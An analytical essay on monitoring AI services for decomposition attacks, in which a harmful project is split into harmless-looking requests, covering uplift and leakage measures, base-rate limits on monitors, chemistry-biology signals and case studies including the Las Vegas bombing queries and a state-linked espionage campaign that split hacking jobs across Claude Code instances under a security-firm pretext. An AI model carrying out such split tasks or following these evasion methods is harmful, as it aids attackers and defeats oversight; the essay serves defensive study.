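# Detecting dangerous requests spread across chemistry, biology and other subjects

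## How a harmful project can hide in harmless-looking requests

Companies that offer AI chatbots and agents to the public, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, typically guard against misuse in two ways. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they run a monitor, a separate system that reads the model's traffic and flags or blocks suspected misuse. Both usually look at one request, or at most one conversation, at a time. This works reasonably well when someone asks outright how to make a weapon, but less well when they ask for the same help in pieces, with a chemistry question in one conversation, a biology question in another and a question about equipment some weeks later. Students, engineers and laboratory staff ask such questions every day, and each question on its own may reveal nothing about the plan.

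Splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless is called decomposition. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that attacks on safeguards have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a user can assemble a forbidden output from permitted ones, so providers should treat this as a security problem and use access controls and user monitoring.

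The obvious remedy is to read requests together, across a conversation, a user's full history, or several accounts. This can catch more harmful projects, but the provider also has to examine far more people who have done nothing wrong. Estimating that tradeoff takes both evidence and simple arithmetic.

### When the parts add up

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, give the idea a formal statement. Let h be a harmful goal, and let q₁, q₂, …, qₖ be the requests into which a user splits it. The requests form a decomposition attack if

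q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, while qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails" in logic, but here it means "is enough to accomplish". The requests together achieve the goal, but no single request does. In the transcripts that Pramod and colleagues work with, k ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven.

A monitor that sees one request at a time could correctly judge each request harmless on its own and still miss the harmful project. Better judgement of single requests would not fix this, because those judgements are already correct.

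The clause about the union is also awkward, because it concerns what the requests accomplish together, and a harmless person could send the same requests. A doctoral student might ask all seven over a term. Much scientific knowledge is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. The definition assumes that the user started from h, but a monitor has to infer from the text whether this is true, so its verdict on a set of requests can only be probabilistic.

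### Intent and uplift

A person who splits a harmful task into several requests spreads out both the evidence of intent and the uplift. Evidence of intent is anything in the requests that indicates what the person wants the answers for. Uplift is how much more able a person is to complete a harmful task with a model than without it. A blunt request for a weapon contains both, but when the task is split up, a monitor may see one without the other.

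Uplift has a fairly exact definition. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, take a set of harmful tasks T and compare two success rates:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T).

Here r_attack is the share of tasks that an attacker completes with help from a strong, safeguarded model, and r_weak is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes alone. The difference is what the strong model adds. Their test used fifty hard biology questions on which the weak model did about as well as guessing. GPT-5, released by OpenAI in 2025, answered about 1% of them when asked directly, mostly because it refused. When the attacker asked for the same knowledge in innocuous pieces and let the weak model combine the answers, the score rose to about half. The questions were multiple-choice, so they tested knowledge and not whether anyone could carry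 out the work in a laboratory. But the result does show that the attacker got substantial help through requests that the strong model didn't refuse.

A finer measure looks at what a person learns about one forbidden question over a series of answers. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, call it impermissible information leakage. Write p₀ for the probability that the person gives to the correct answer before talking to the model, and p₁ for the probability afterwards. Then

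leakage = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

The logarithm measures how far the belief has moved, and multiplying by p₁ gives more weight to changes that end in a confident belief. Someone who goes from 10% to 90% and someone who goes from 0.1% to 0.9% have both become nine times more confident, but only the first now more or less knows the answer. With natural logarithms, the formula gives about 2.0 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The result doesn't depend on whether any single reply was forbidden. Glukhov and Han's group also prove that a defence which guarantees a limit on this leakage must reduce usefulness to some extent, including for harmless users, because they want some of the same information.

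So uplift can be high even when intent is invisible, because a person can learn what they came for through questions that all read like coursework. The reverse happens when a user states a harmful aim and the model declines. The intent is then plain, but there is no uplift. Pramod and colleagues built 1,644 transcripts of roughly this kind, called refusal twins, each of which copies a harmful transcript up to some point and then has the assistant refuse. Most of the monitoring models tested flagged between 28% and 48% of the twins in which the refusal came at the first harmful step, even when instructed to judge the assistant's actions and not the user's words.

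Pramod and colleagues score these flags as false alarms because the assistant did nothing harmful. That makes sense for a monitor meant to block harmful answers, but it seems wrong for one that helps a provider decide whether to keep serving an account. A refused request for help with a weapon may be the best evidence of intent the provider will ever have, and it would be odd to discard it because the model refused.

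### What a monitor can read together

A monitor can judge a single message, a conversation, an account or a group of accounts. Each wider scope reveals more of a project spread across many requests, but requires the provider to store more data about more people.

Judging each message on its own requires no stored data and catches people who openly state what they want. It does poorly against decomposed requests for knowledge, for the reason given in the formal definition. Agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, are a partial exception. In Pramod and colleagues' benchmark, a monitor given only the assistant's current message still flagged 78% of the harmful transcripts, at a setting that flagged no more than 10% of the harmless ones. This is probably because an agent must at some point take a step that looks harmful without any context, such as drafting the fraudulent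 email or logging in with the stolen password. A person collecting facts about chemistry does not have to take such a step in the chat.

A monitor that reads the conversation so far needs the transcript only until the conversation ends. That extra context raised the share of harmful transcripts flagged from 78% to 96% in the same test, under the same limit on false alarms. One language model wrote all of the assistant's turns and simulated all the tools in this benchmark, so real traffic may well be harder to monitor. Users can also start a new conversation at any time, and this monitor would not see the earlier one.

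A monitor that tracks accounts can connect a refused request in March with an ordinary-looking one in May, or detect which subjects a person combines over time. The provider must store past requests and tie them to one stable identifier, an assumption that Brown and Sabbaghi's group state openly. An account also may not correspond to one person, since someone may hold several accounts and thousands of people may share a company account.

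The remaining case is a project spread across a group of accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, studied hacking tasks, not chemistry or biology, and spread each task over many agent sessions as if they belonged to separate users. A standard monitor, reading one session at a time, caught these attacks only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds. They propose a stateful monitor, which judges new requests using evidence kept from earlier ones, in this case from other people's sessions. It caught attacks about 30% earlier, though the advantage shrank as the volume of harmless traffic grew very large. The provider must keep transcripts from a great many users in a comparable form and check each new request against them. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions",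 which fits this kind best because a stranger's questions can affect how a user's own are judged.

### Recall, false alarms and precision

Comparing such monitors requires a few measures, including recall, the share of harmful cases that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that it flags. Researchers can measure both by running the monitor on cases they know to be harmful or harmless and counting how many of each it flags.

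Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. It is the number that matters to the employee who opens the flagged files and to the customers whose files are opened. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases that are harmful, as well as on recall and the false-positive rate.

Most monitors give each case a score, and the operator sets the threshold above which a case is flagged. A lower threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. The computer scientist Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates this with a rule that calls everything with a large red nose a clown. The rule finds all the clowns, but also Rudolph the reindeer. The ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, the AUC, is the probability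 that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard 3, a freely available safety classifier from Meta, reached an AUC of 0.60 when Brown and Sabbaghi's group gave it single prompts from decomposed tasks, and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to stop a model from refusing.

The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it can make them look better than they would be in practice. It averages over every threshold, including those no provider could use because they would flag half of all harmless users. Two detectors with the same AUC may perform very differently at the very low false-positive rates that a large service needs.

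A false-positive rate means little unless we know whether it is measured per message or per user. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, and a harmless user sends a thousand messages in a year. If the errors were independent, the user's chance of being flagged at least once would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If a single flag were enough to mark an account, this seemingly low rate would put most users this active under suspicion.

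### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to forget the base rate when they judge what an alarm means. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate, for the sick and the healthy alike, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, though most people guess much higher. Among 10,000 people, the test will probably find the one who is ill, but it will also give a positive result for about 100 of the 9,999 who are not.

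The calculation is an application of Bayes' theorem. With base rate b, recall r and false-positive rate f,

precision = b·r / (b·r + (1 − b)·f).

When b is tiny, 1 − b is close to 1, so the false-positive rate must be about as small as b for precision to be reasonably high. Raising recall hardly helps, because recall cannot exceed 1.

Axelsson was writing about software that watches a computer network for intruders. He imagined a small site with a million log entries a day and two intrusions, each leaving ten entries, which makes the base rate 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions at that false-positive rate, 58% of its alarms would still be real. But at a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if it caught every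 intrusion. He concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit how useful such a system can be.

He was also pessimistic about the people who respond to alarms. No one had run experiments on security staff, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships. These suggested to him that if half the alarms were false, most operators would already have lost faith in the device. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that acting on every alarm is expensive, but ignoring alarms makes the system useless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals as a compromise.

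A large AI service has a far lower base rate than Axelsson's network. Nobody knows the true number of harmful users, but as an illustration, a provider might have 1.2 billion users, 500 of whom are working on something gravely harmful. The base rate would then be about 1 in 2.4 million. In this example, the provider's monitor judges whole accounts, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which would be an excellent result in most published tests.

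| | Users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 500 | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless | about 1.2 billion | about 1.2 million | about 1.199 billion |

The monitor flags 450 of the 500 harmful users, but also about 1.2 million harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 0.04%, or roughly one harmful user in every 2,700 flags. Harmful users are 900 times as likely to be flagged as harmless ones (a likelihood ratio of 900), but harmless users outnumber them 2.4 million to one. An employee who reviewed 100 flagged accounts a day would see a harmful one about once every five working weeks, and would have to recognise it after reviewing thousands of harmless ones.

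For half the flags to be correct, there could be only 450 false flags, the same as the number of correct ones. Dividing 450 by 1.2 billion gives a false-positive rate of about 4 in 10 million, which is more than 2,500 times stricter than the 0.1% in the example. If the guess of 500 is too low and the true number is 5,000, the rate could rise to about 4 in a million, which is still very demanding. Even then, half the flags would be false, which is too many by Axelsson's reading of the evidence on operators.

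Published tests use very different settings. Pramod and colleagues allow their monitors to flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. Brown and Bhargav's group report that their standard monitor catches essentially all attacks confined to a single session at a false-positive rate of 5% per session. These settings are sensible for comparing methods, though per-session rates don't translate directly into per-account rates. But a reader could easily mistake a good score in such a test for evidence that the monitor is ready for a billion users. The share of harmful cases in a test can also mislead. Brown and Bhargav's group hid 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, so about 1% of their cases were harmful. At that base rate, the monitor in the illustration would have a precision of about 90%, even though its error rates would be unchanged.

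Tests of this size also could not confirm a false-positive rate as low as 4 in 10 million. By a common statistical rule of thumb, that would take about eight million harmless cases in a row without a false alarm. A provider can estimate the rate more easily from live traffic. Nearly all its users are harmless, so the share of users its monitor flags is approximately the false-positive rate. The provider cannot measure recall from its own traffic, because it has no list of the harmful users its monitor missed.

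A provider can treat a flag as a reason for a closer look rather than as proof of harm, so that a slower and more careful check covers only the flagged accounts. It can also raise the base rate by monitoring fewer people. If all 500 harmful users in the illustration were among one million accounts that ask advanced questions in one sensitive field, the same monitor applied only to those accounts would produce 450 true flags and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 31%. But this approach depends on harmful users asking their revealing questions within that field. A person who spreads a project over chemistry, biology and other subjects may never ask enough questions in any one of them to be included in the monitored group.

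## Chemistry and biology in one conversation as a warning sign

Spreading a project over several subjects could itself reveal misuse. The simplest proposal is to raise an account's suspicion score whenever its user asks about both chemistry and biology. This is a cross-topic signal, meaning evidence of misuse that comes from the combination of subjects rather than from any one request. It would require only a program that sorts messages by subject, and it would work even if every message looked harmless.

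The value of this warning sign depends on how many harmful users and how many harmless users combine chemistry and biology in one conversation. Arguments for using it are mostly about the harmful users, while arguments against it are mostly about the harmless ones.

### Where the two kinds of weapon overlap

Some dangerous substances belong to both chemistry and biology. The clearest examples are toxins, the poisons that living organisms make. A biologist might study how an organism produces a toxin, while a chemist studies its structure. Toxins also fall under both the treaty that bans chemical weapons and the one that bans biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers them as toxic chemicals, and the full title of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), as given in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), includes "Toxin Weapons".

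In 2011 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the chemical treaty, set up a group of scientists from industry, universities and defence laboratories to study this overlap. The group reported in *Convergence of Chemistry and Biology* (2014) that the fields were converging from both sides. Manufacturers were using living cells and enzymes to make chemicals that once came from conventional chemical plants, and the group cited an estimate that such methods would account for about 10% of chemical production by 2020. Chemists were also learning to synthesise molecules that once came only from living things, including whole genes.

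Toxins alone vary widely. The treaty's schedules, which list the chemicals subject to inspection, name only two toxins, saxitoxin and ricin. Saxitoxin is a small molecule, while ricin is a protein roughly 200 times heavier. Understanding both requires a fair amount of reading in chemistry and in biology. So does understanding bioregulators, substances the body makes to control things like blood pressure, sleep and mood. Some commentators feared that bioregulators could become weapons, though the group thought this concern somewhat overstated.

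The OPCW has continued to follow the subject. In 2022 its advisory board heard from a separate group on the analysis of biological toxins (OPCW, 2022). By 2025 it had a working group on AI, but the Director-General still urged the board to monitor synthetic biology, industrial biotechnology and laboratory automation (OPCW, 2025).

So some harmful projects would probably require knowledge from both fields, but the 2014 findings suggest that many would not. The OPCW group knew of no advantage in using biological methods to make classical chemical weapons such as nerve agents. A person interested in those weapons might never ask about biology, in which case a cross-topic signal would miss them. The group also rated the threat from chemically synthesised toxins as low, because of practical limits on scale and complexity. These judgements are now twelve years old. The group expected that cheaper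 and better technology might change some of them, and recommended reviewing the question about every five years.

### The harmless people who combine them

The convergence of chemistry and biology makes a conversation that combines them a plausible warning sign, but it also makes such conversations common among people with no harmful purpose. Pharmacologists study what chemicals do to the body, and toxicologists study how chemicals damage it. Agrochemists design substances to kill weeds or insects while sparing crops and people. Chemical biologists use synthetic molecules to investigate living cells. All of them combine the two subjects in their ordinary work, and several routinely ask what makes a substance poisonous.

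By 2014 the OPCW group was describing research teams from many disciplines as "becoming the norm". It cited a 2012 survey that found 68 products of synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms from designed parts, in development or on sale across seven sectors. Chemicals were the largest sector, with 25. One of the field's best-known achievements was a yeast engineered to make the starting material for a malaria drug. A student competition in synthetic biology drew about 2,500 participants in 2013 and had some 17,000 former participants. A system that flagged conversations for combining chemistry and biology would probably flag all of these people.

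Some of the conversations that look most alarming would come from people working on protection against chemical attacks. The group described research into proteins that could treat nerve-agent poisoning and enzymes that could clean up after an attack. A scientist on such a project might ask about nerve agents, human toxicity and protein engineering in one conversation. Someone who saw only the list of subjects would find it hard to tell this scientist from a person planning an attack.

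Many people outside these professions would also set off the signal, such as a secondary-school student revising for chemistry and biology exams, or a gardener who asks which weedkiller to use and then whether it could make the dog ill. An account shared by a chemist and a biologist would show the combination even if each asked only about their own subject.

There is also no clear way to decide what counts as a combination. A question about how aspirin reduces a fever concerns a molecule, an enzyme and a symptom. One subject classifier might label it chemistry, another biology and a third both. How often the signal appears could therefore change a lot with the classifier, even with the same users and questions. A stricter rule might count only separate questions, one clearly about chemistry and another clearly about biology. But this would exclude many questions about toxins, which are the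 best reason for having the signal.

The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses a similar difficulty by defining weapons according to purpose. Under the treaty, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted use and its type and quantity fit that use. The treaty can therefore cover chemicals that nobody has invented yet without banning the pharmaceutical industry. A monitor that only counts the subjects in a conversation has no information about purpose and usually none about quantity.

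### How Anthropic and OpenAI group the two risks

AI companies often put chemical and biological weapons in one category, which might seem to support treating a mix of the two subjects as a warning sign. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when more capable models require stronger safeguards, covers both kinds of weapons with two thresholds, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, an online summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.

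CB-2 is harder to reach. Anthropic (2026) revised this threshold in May 2026 to more closely match the danger it had in mind. The earlier wording concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* describes the new test as whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic later judged that its Mythos and Fable 5 models met CB-1 but not CB-2.

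An early version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which plays a similar role to Anthropic's policy, grouped chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats together. The 2025 version made "Biological and Chemical" a category of its own and moved nuclear and radiological threats to a list of risks for further research. A model reaches the "High" level in this category if it gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" level includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

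However, OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May 2026, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements and again groups all four threats together. The older framework may also change. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

A good case exists for testing models on chemical and biological risks separately. A pathogen can multiply and spread after its release, but a chemical cannot, so the harm it does is limited by the amount produced. Testers can organise much of biology around particular organisms and toxins, while chemical danger also depends on the reaction, the scale of production and how people come into contact with the substance. A model may recognise every entry on a list of dangerous chemicals and be useless for making any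 of them, or do badly on the list and still be good at solving practical problems in a laboratory. If biologists design most of the combined tests, they could easily miss these practical abilities.

In a footnote to its framework, OpenAI promises safeguards against both chemical and biological threats. It gives priority to biological tests, and uses their results as indicators for the whole category, because biological threats could be more severe. This priority is sensible, and the two fields share many laboratory methods, but a model with unusually strong chemistry and mediocre biology could be more dangerous than its category rating suggests.

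This gives little support to a cross-topic signal. The companies classify what a model can do, and a model can cross either company's first threshold through chemical weapons alone or biological weapons alone. They group the subjects because the harms and safeguards are similar. That doesn't mean a user who asks about both is more dangerous than one who asks many questions about only one.

### What a weak signal is worth

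Even a signal that most harmless scientists would trigger could carry some information. The likelihood ratio measures how much. It is how many times more often a signal appears among harmful users than among harmless ones:

LR = P(signal | harmful) / P(signal | harmless).

The vertical bar means "given that the user is". A ratio of 1 means that the signal leaves the estimated probability of harm unchanged, and a ratio below 1 means that the signal lowers it.

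Bayes' theorem has a simple form when we write it in odds. If the probability of something is p, its odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4. After we see a signal,

posterior odds = prior odds × LR.

Suppose that 60% of harmful users and 20% of harmless users combine chemistry and biology. The likelihood ratio is then 3. If 500 of a provider's 1.2 billion users are harmful, as in the earlier example, the prior odds are about 4 in 10 million, and the signal raises them to roughly 1 in 800,000. A user who combines the subjects is about three times as likely to be harmful as the average user, but is still almost certainly harmless.

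These percentages are invented, but the real ratio has an upper limit. The top of the fraction, which is the signal's recall, cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share of harmless users who show the signal. If one harmless user in twenty combines the subjects, the ratio is at most 20. Even if every harmful user combined them, the odds would rise only to about 1 in 120,000. A provider could estimate this limit from its own traffic, but not the recall.

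A monitor could also combine several weak signals. It might look for users who combine chemistry and biology, ask about laboratory equipment, ask about toxicity and ask about the rules for buying restricted materials. Suppose that each of these four signals has a ratio of 3. If they are independent, we can multiply the ratios:

3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

Independence here means that one signal makes another neither more nor less likely, both among harmful users and among harmless ones. Together, the four weak signals multiply the prior odds by 81, from 4 in 10 million to about 1 in 30,000. It would take fourteen independent signals of this strength to make a user more likely to be harmful than harmless.

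Requiring all four signals also lowers recall. If each signal appears in 60% of harmful users, only about 13% of them show all four (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.13). The monitor would select 65 of the 500 harmful users, along with about 1.9 million harmless users. A scoring system could instead add up whichever signals a user shows, but most harmful users would then have lower scores.

### When one profession explains all four signals

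The four signals in the illustration are almost certainly not independent. A toxicologist would show all of them because of her job. Once she has combined chemistry and biology, questions about equipment and toxicity are to be expected, so counting each of these as fresh evidence would overstate the evidence against her.

For two signals s₁ and s₂, the correct calculation is

LR(s₁ and s₂) = LR(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, harmful) / P(s₂ | s₁, harmless).

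The second fraction covers only people who have already shown the first signal. Questions about laboratory equipment may be fairly unusual among harmless users as a whole, but they are much more common among harmless users who combine chemistry and biology, so the second signal is weaker evidence than its own ratio suggests.

A small group of professionals can cause a large error. In the table below, each signal still appears in 60% of harmful users and 20% of harmless ones, so each alone has a ratio of 3. The only change is that some harmless users show all four signals because of their work or studies. The signals remain independent among everyone else, including the 500 harmful users.

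| Harmless users whose work produces all four signals | Harmless users with all four signals | True combined ratio | Odds that a selected user is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 million | 81 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1% | 13.6 million | 11 | 1 in 210,000 |
| 5% | 60.7 million | 2.6 | 1 in 940,000 |

When 5% of harmless users do such work, the four signals together are slightly weaker evidence than any one alone. A monitor that multiplied the separate ratios would still report 81, overstating the odds by a factor of about 30. The separate ratios are the same in every row, so checking them would not reveal the mistake.

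Harmful users' signals may also be connected, since a project could require all four kinds of question. This would help the monitor, but only to a limited extent. If every harmful user who showed one signal also showed the other three, the ratio in the last row would rise from 2.6 to about 12.

A monitor could give little weight to signals that a user's apparent profession explains, and more weight to those it doesn't. This seems better than multiplying without considering profession, but users can misstate their profession, and a provider may know nothing about it. People also ask about things unrelated to their work, so a monitor that looked for combinations that users' jobs don't explain would flag a lot of novelists, hobbyists and students changing fields.

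### The objection from counterterrorism

American officials faced a similar problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they considered searching large databases for signs of terrorist planning. A National Research Council committee of scientists and security experts examined this idea in *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008) and concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Its main reason was that unusual patterns have many more innocent explanations than terrorist ones, so false leads would exhaust investigators before they found many terrorists.

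The combination of chemistry and biology is a worse signal than the ones the National Research Council committee had in mind, because it isn't unusual. But the committee's comparison with fraud detection is probably more useful here than its general pessimism. Banks have some success searching for suspicious patterns because they have many past frauds to learn from and eventually find out whether most alarms were correct. A call to the customer usually resolves a false alarm. Terrorists are too rare to provide such data, and the committee attributes the weakness of data mining in counterterrorism to how little anyone knows about which patterns indicate terrorism.

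An AI provider is somewhere between the bank and the intelligence agency. It has complete records of what its users asked, which most investigators lack. It can also ask a customer what a project is for, though a dangerous customer can lie. But it has few confirmed cases of serious chemical or biological misuse to learn from.

One reply to the National Research Council committee is that every method produces false alarms. The Noisy Channel (2008), a blog whose writer had not yet read the full report, argued that the important question was whether data mining worked better than the alternatives. This is correct but incomplete. The committee did not reject pattern searches altogether, and thought their main use was to help people decide where to send scarce investigators. But it said that being better than nothing was too low a standard for using a system, and it ruled out arrests, searches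 or denials of rights based on a pattern alone.

The earlier example shows the difference between these uses. If combining chemistry and biology were the only reason to open a user's file, with a ratio of 3, an employee who read 100 files a day would find a harmful user about once in 8,000 working days, or more than thirty years. But if the provider already has the account monitor from that example, about one in every 2,700 flagged accounts is harmful. Among the flagged accounts that also combine the two subjects, about one in 900 will be harmful. If the employee starts with those, the wait for each harmful account falls from about 27 working days to about nine.

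This second use exposes no additional accounts to human review, since the monitor has already flagged everyone in the queue. But 180 of the 450 harmful accounts it flagged don't combine the subjects, so they would wait longer. The benefit also depends on the signal adding new information. If the monitor already reacts to scientific vocabulary, most of the flagged accounts may belong to scientists, who combine the subjects anyway, and the ratio within the queue could be close to 1.

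The committee also had a moral objection. It distinguished evidence of capability, such as training or the purchase of suspicious items, from evidence of intent, such as what a person reads or searches for online. Judging intent is more subjective, and the committee considered it a greater intrusion on privacy. It warned that suspecting people for their "intellectual explorations" was a step towards punishing thought, though it accepted that governments could examine such evidence with special precautions. Questions to a chatbot don't fit neatly into either category, because a person may use them to explore an idea and acquire a skill at the same time. A list of the subjects someone asks about is weak evidence of capability or intent, because it shows roughly what they are learning about but not how much they have learned or why they want to know.

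Closing an account is much less serious than an arrest, so a company may reasonably act on less evidence than a government. But a researcher is still harmed if she loses access to a tool she uses every day, and under this signal she would lose access for doing her job.

The committee was more hopeful about searches for specific patterns. Investigators might know a pattern from earlier attacks, or work it out because an attacker would have only a few ways to reach a particular target. An AI provider using this approach would replace "chemistry and biology" with a much narrower set of steps that a known kind of project requires and ordinary work rarely combines. Such a pattern could have a far higher likelihood ratio, because far fewer harmless people would match it, but it would miss any project its designers had not imagined.

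The committee suggested testing such patterns before using them. Researchers could hide artificial records of terrorist activity in a large database and see whether a search finds them, although this shows only that the search works if the designers' assumptions are right. They could do the same with records of real attackers, such as those of 11 September, whose behaviour investigators had reconstructed in detail. The committee considered success on past cases necessary but not sufficient, because the next attack might be unlike any before it.

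## Recorded misuse that investigators pieced together

A provider that wanted to test its patterns on past attackers, as the National Research Council committee suggested, would have few public cases to use. Brown and Sabbaghi's group illustrate decomposition with two cases from 2025, an explosion in Las Vegas and a scheme to win remote jobs under false identities. Brown and Bhargav's group use an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed later that year. In all three cases, someone eventually connected requests that had been spread over many tasks. But some of the requests were less innocent than short summaries suggest, and the people who connected them often had information that a monitor would lack.

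### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army sergeant, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven people suffered minor injuries. *Man who exploded Cybertruck outside Trump hotel in Las Vegas* (Catalini, 2025) reports that Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. According to CBS News' *Tesla Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to plan Las Vegas attack, police say*, he also looked into how much explosive he would need, where to buy fireworks and how to buy a phone without identifying himself.

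Most of these questions have ordinary explanations. Sport shooters use exploding targets, and someone who asks about fireworks law is probably trying to obey it. Brown and Sabbaghi's group treat the case as a harmful project split into harmless-looking questions, and they quote only the three topics in Catalini's list.

Livelsberger's 22 queries to ChatGPT are a poor fit for the formal definition of decomposition, which requires every request to be harmless on its own. For the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025), a reporter put the queries to ChatGPT again. It answered 21 of them in depth and refused one, about making sure that the explosive went off. One of the queries it answered was about which pistol could set the material off. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the newspaper that a model should plainly refuse to give some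 of these answers. At least two of the queries revealed a good deal by themselves, and a monitor that read single messages might have caught them.

The reporter's test doesn't show what ChatGPT told Livelsberger, since its answers can vary and OpenAI may have changed the model in the meantime. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him public information along with warnings. Andrew Maynard, who studies new technologies at Arizona State University, agreed that Livelsberger could have found it all elsewhere. ChatGPT probably helped him mainly by saving time, as the reporter got answers to all the queries in under eight minutes. Police could not say exactly what had set off the explosion, so it isn't clear that the answers made any difference to the device.

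Police connected the queries after the explosion, when they already knew Livelsberger's name and what he had done. He had no criminal record, and neither the police nor the FBI had been watching him. OpenAI could see the queries beforehand, but the police could not. The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, doubted that the queries could have raised any flags before the explosion, and he was right about the police. Livelsberger asked his questions the day before he rented the truck in Denver, so OpenAI would have had to act before he collected it and reached Las Vegas.

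### Fraudulent job applications

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (February 2025) describes a group of accounts whose users invented job applicants and tried to get them hired. The users asked ChatGPT for CVs, cover letters and online profiles, often tailored to a particular vacancy. They also invented referees for the applicants, wrote posts to recruit Americans who would keep company laptops at home, and got help with interview questions. Some appeared to have been hired, and then used ChatGPT to write code and message their colleagues.

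Many honest people ask for help with job applications, and many programmers ask for help with their work. The combination was more unusual, because an honest applicant has no reason to write a CV and also invent a referee to vouch for it. Here too, some requests looked suspicious on their own. The users asked for excuses for avoiding video calls and for logging in from countries where they weren't supposed to be working.

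OpenAI's second *Deceptive Employment Scheme* report (June 2025) distinguishes core operators, who automated the CVs and recruited helpers, from people who were probably their contractors. The contractors used ChatGPT to complete applications and to write what looked like messages to the core operators about pay and the false identities. These messages are much better evidence of a common project than similar cover letters would be.

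OpenAI's investigators made the connections, but the company doesn't explain what first drew their attention to the accounts. They had help from Microsoft and Google, which had already described a similar scheme potentially connected to North Korea. This was close to the committee's idea of searching for a pattern known from earlier attacks. Brown and Sabbaghi's group concludes that OpenAI had to reason over many users' histories together, which is plausible but goes beyond what OpenAI says about its method.

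The investigators were too late to prevent some of the harm. In February OpenAI banned dozens of accounts, but some of their users had apparently already obtained jobs. In June the company could not tell how far the scheme had succeeded.

OpenAI sees the June case as hopeful because the operators used ChatGPT at every step, which let investigators see the whole operation. A person who splits a project into many requests to one provider may evade a monitor that reads each request separately, but also leaves a longer record. This is probably why OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) emphasises patterns of behaviour over isolated interactions.

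The record is often incomplete, however. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that misuse seldom stays on one platform and may involve several companies' models. One user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI could infer more by connecting the refusal to the editing requests than from either alone, but it saw almost nothing of the work in between.

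### An espionage campaign divided among AI agents

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

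The group's software divided each attack into technical jobs, such as looking for weaknesses in a system or checking whether a password worked, and assigned them to separate instances of Claude. Anthropic says that each job looked legitimate in isolation. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms, which do similar work for clients who want to test their defences. The software tracked the whole attack and combined the results from many sessions, but each instance of Claude had access only to its own part, as would a monitor that reads one session at a time.

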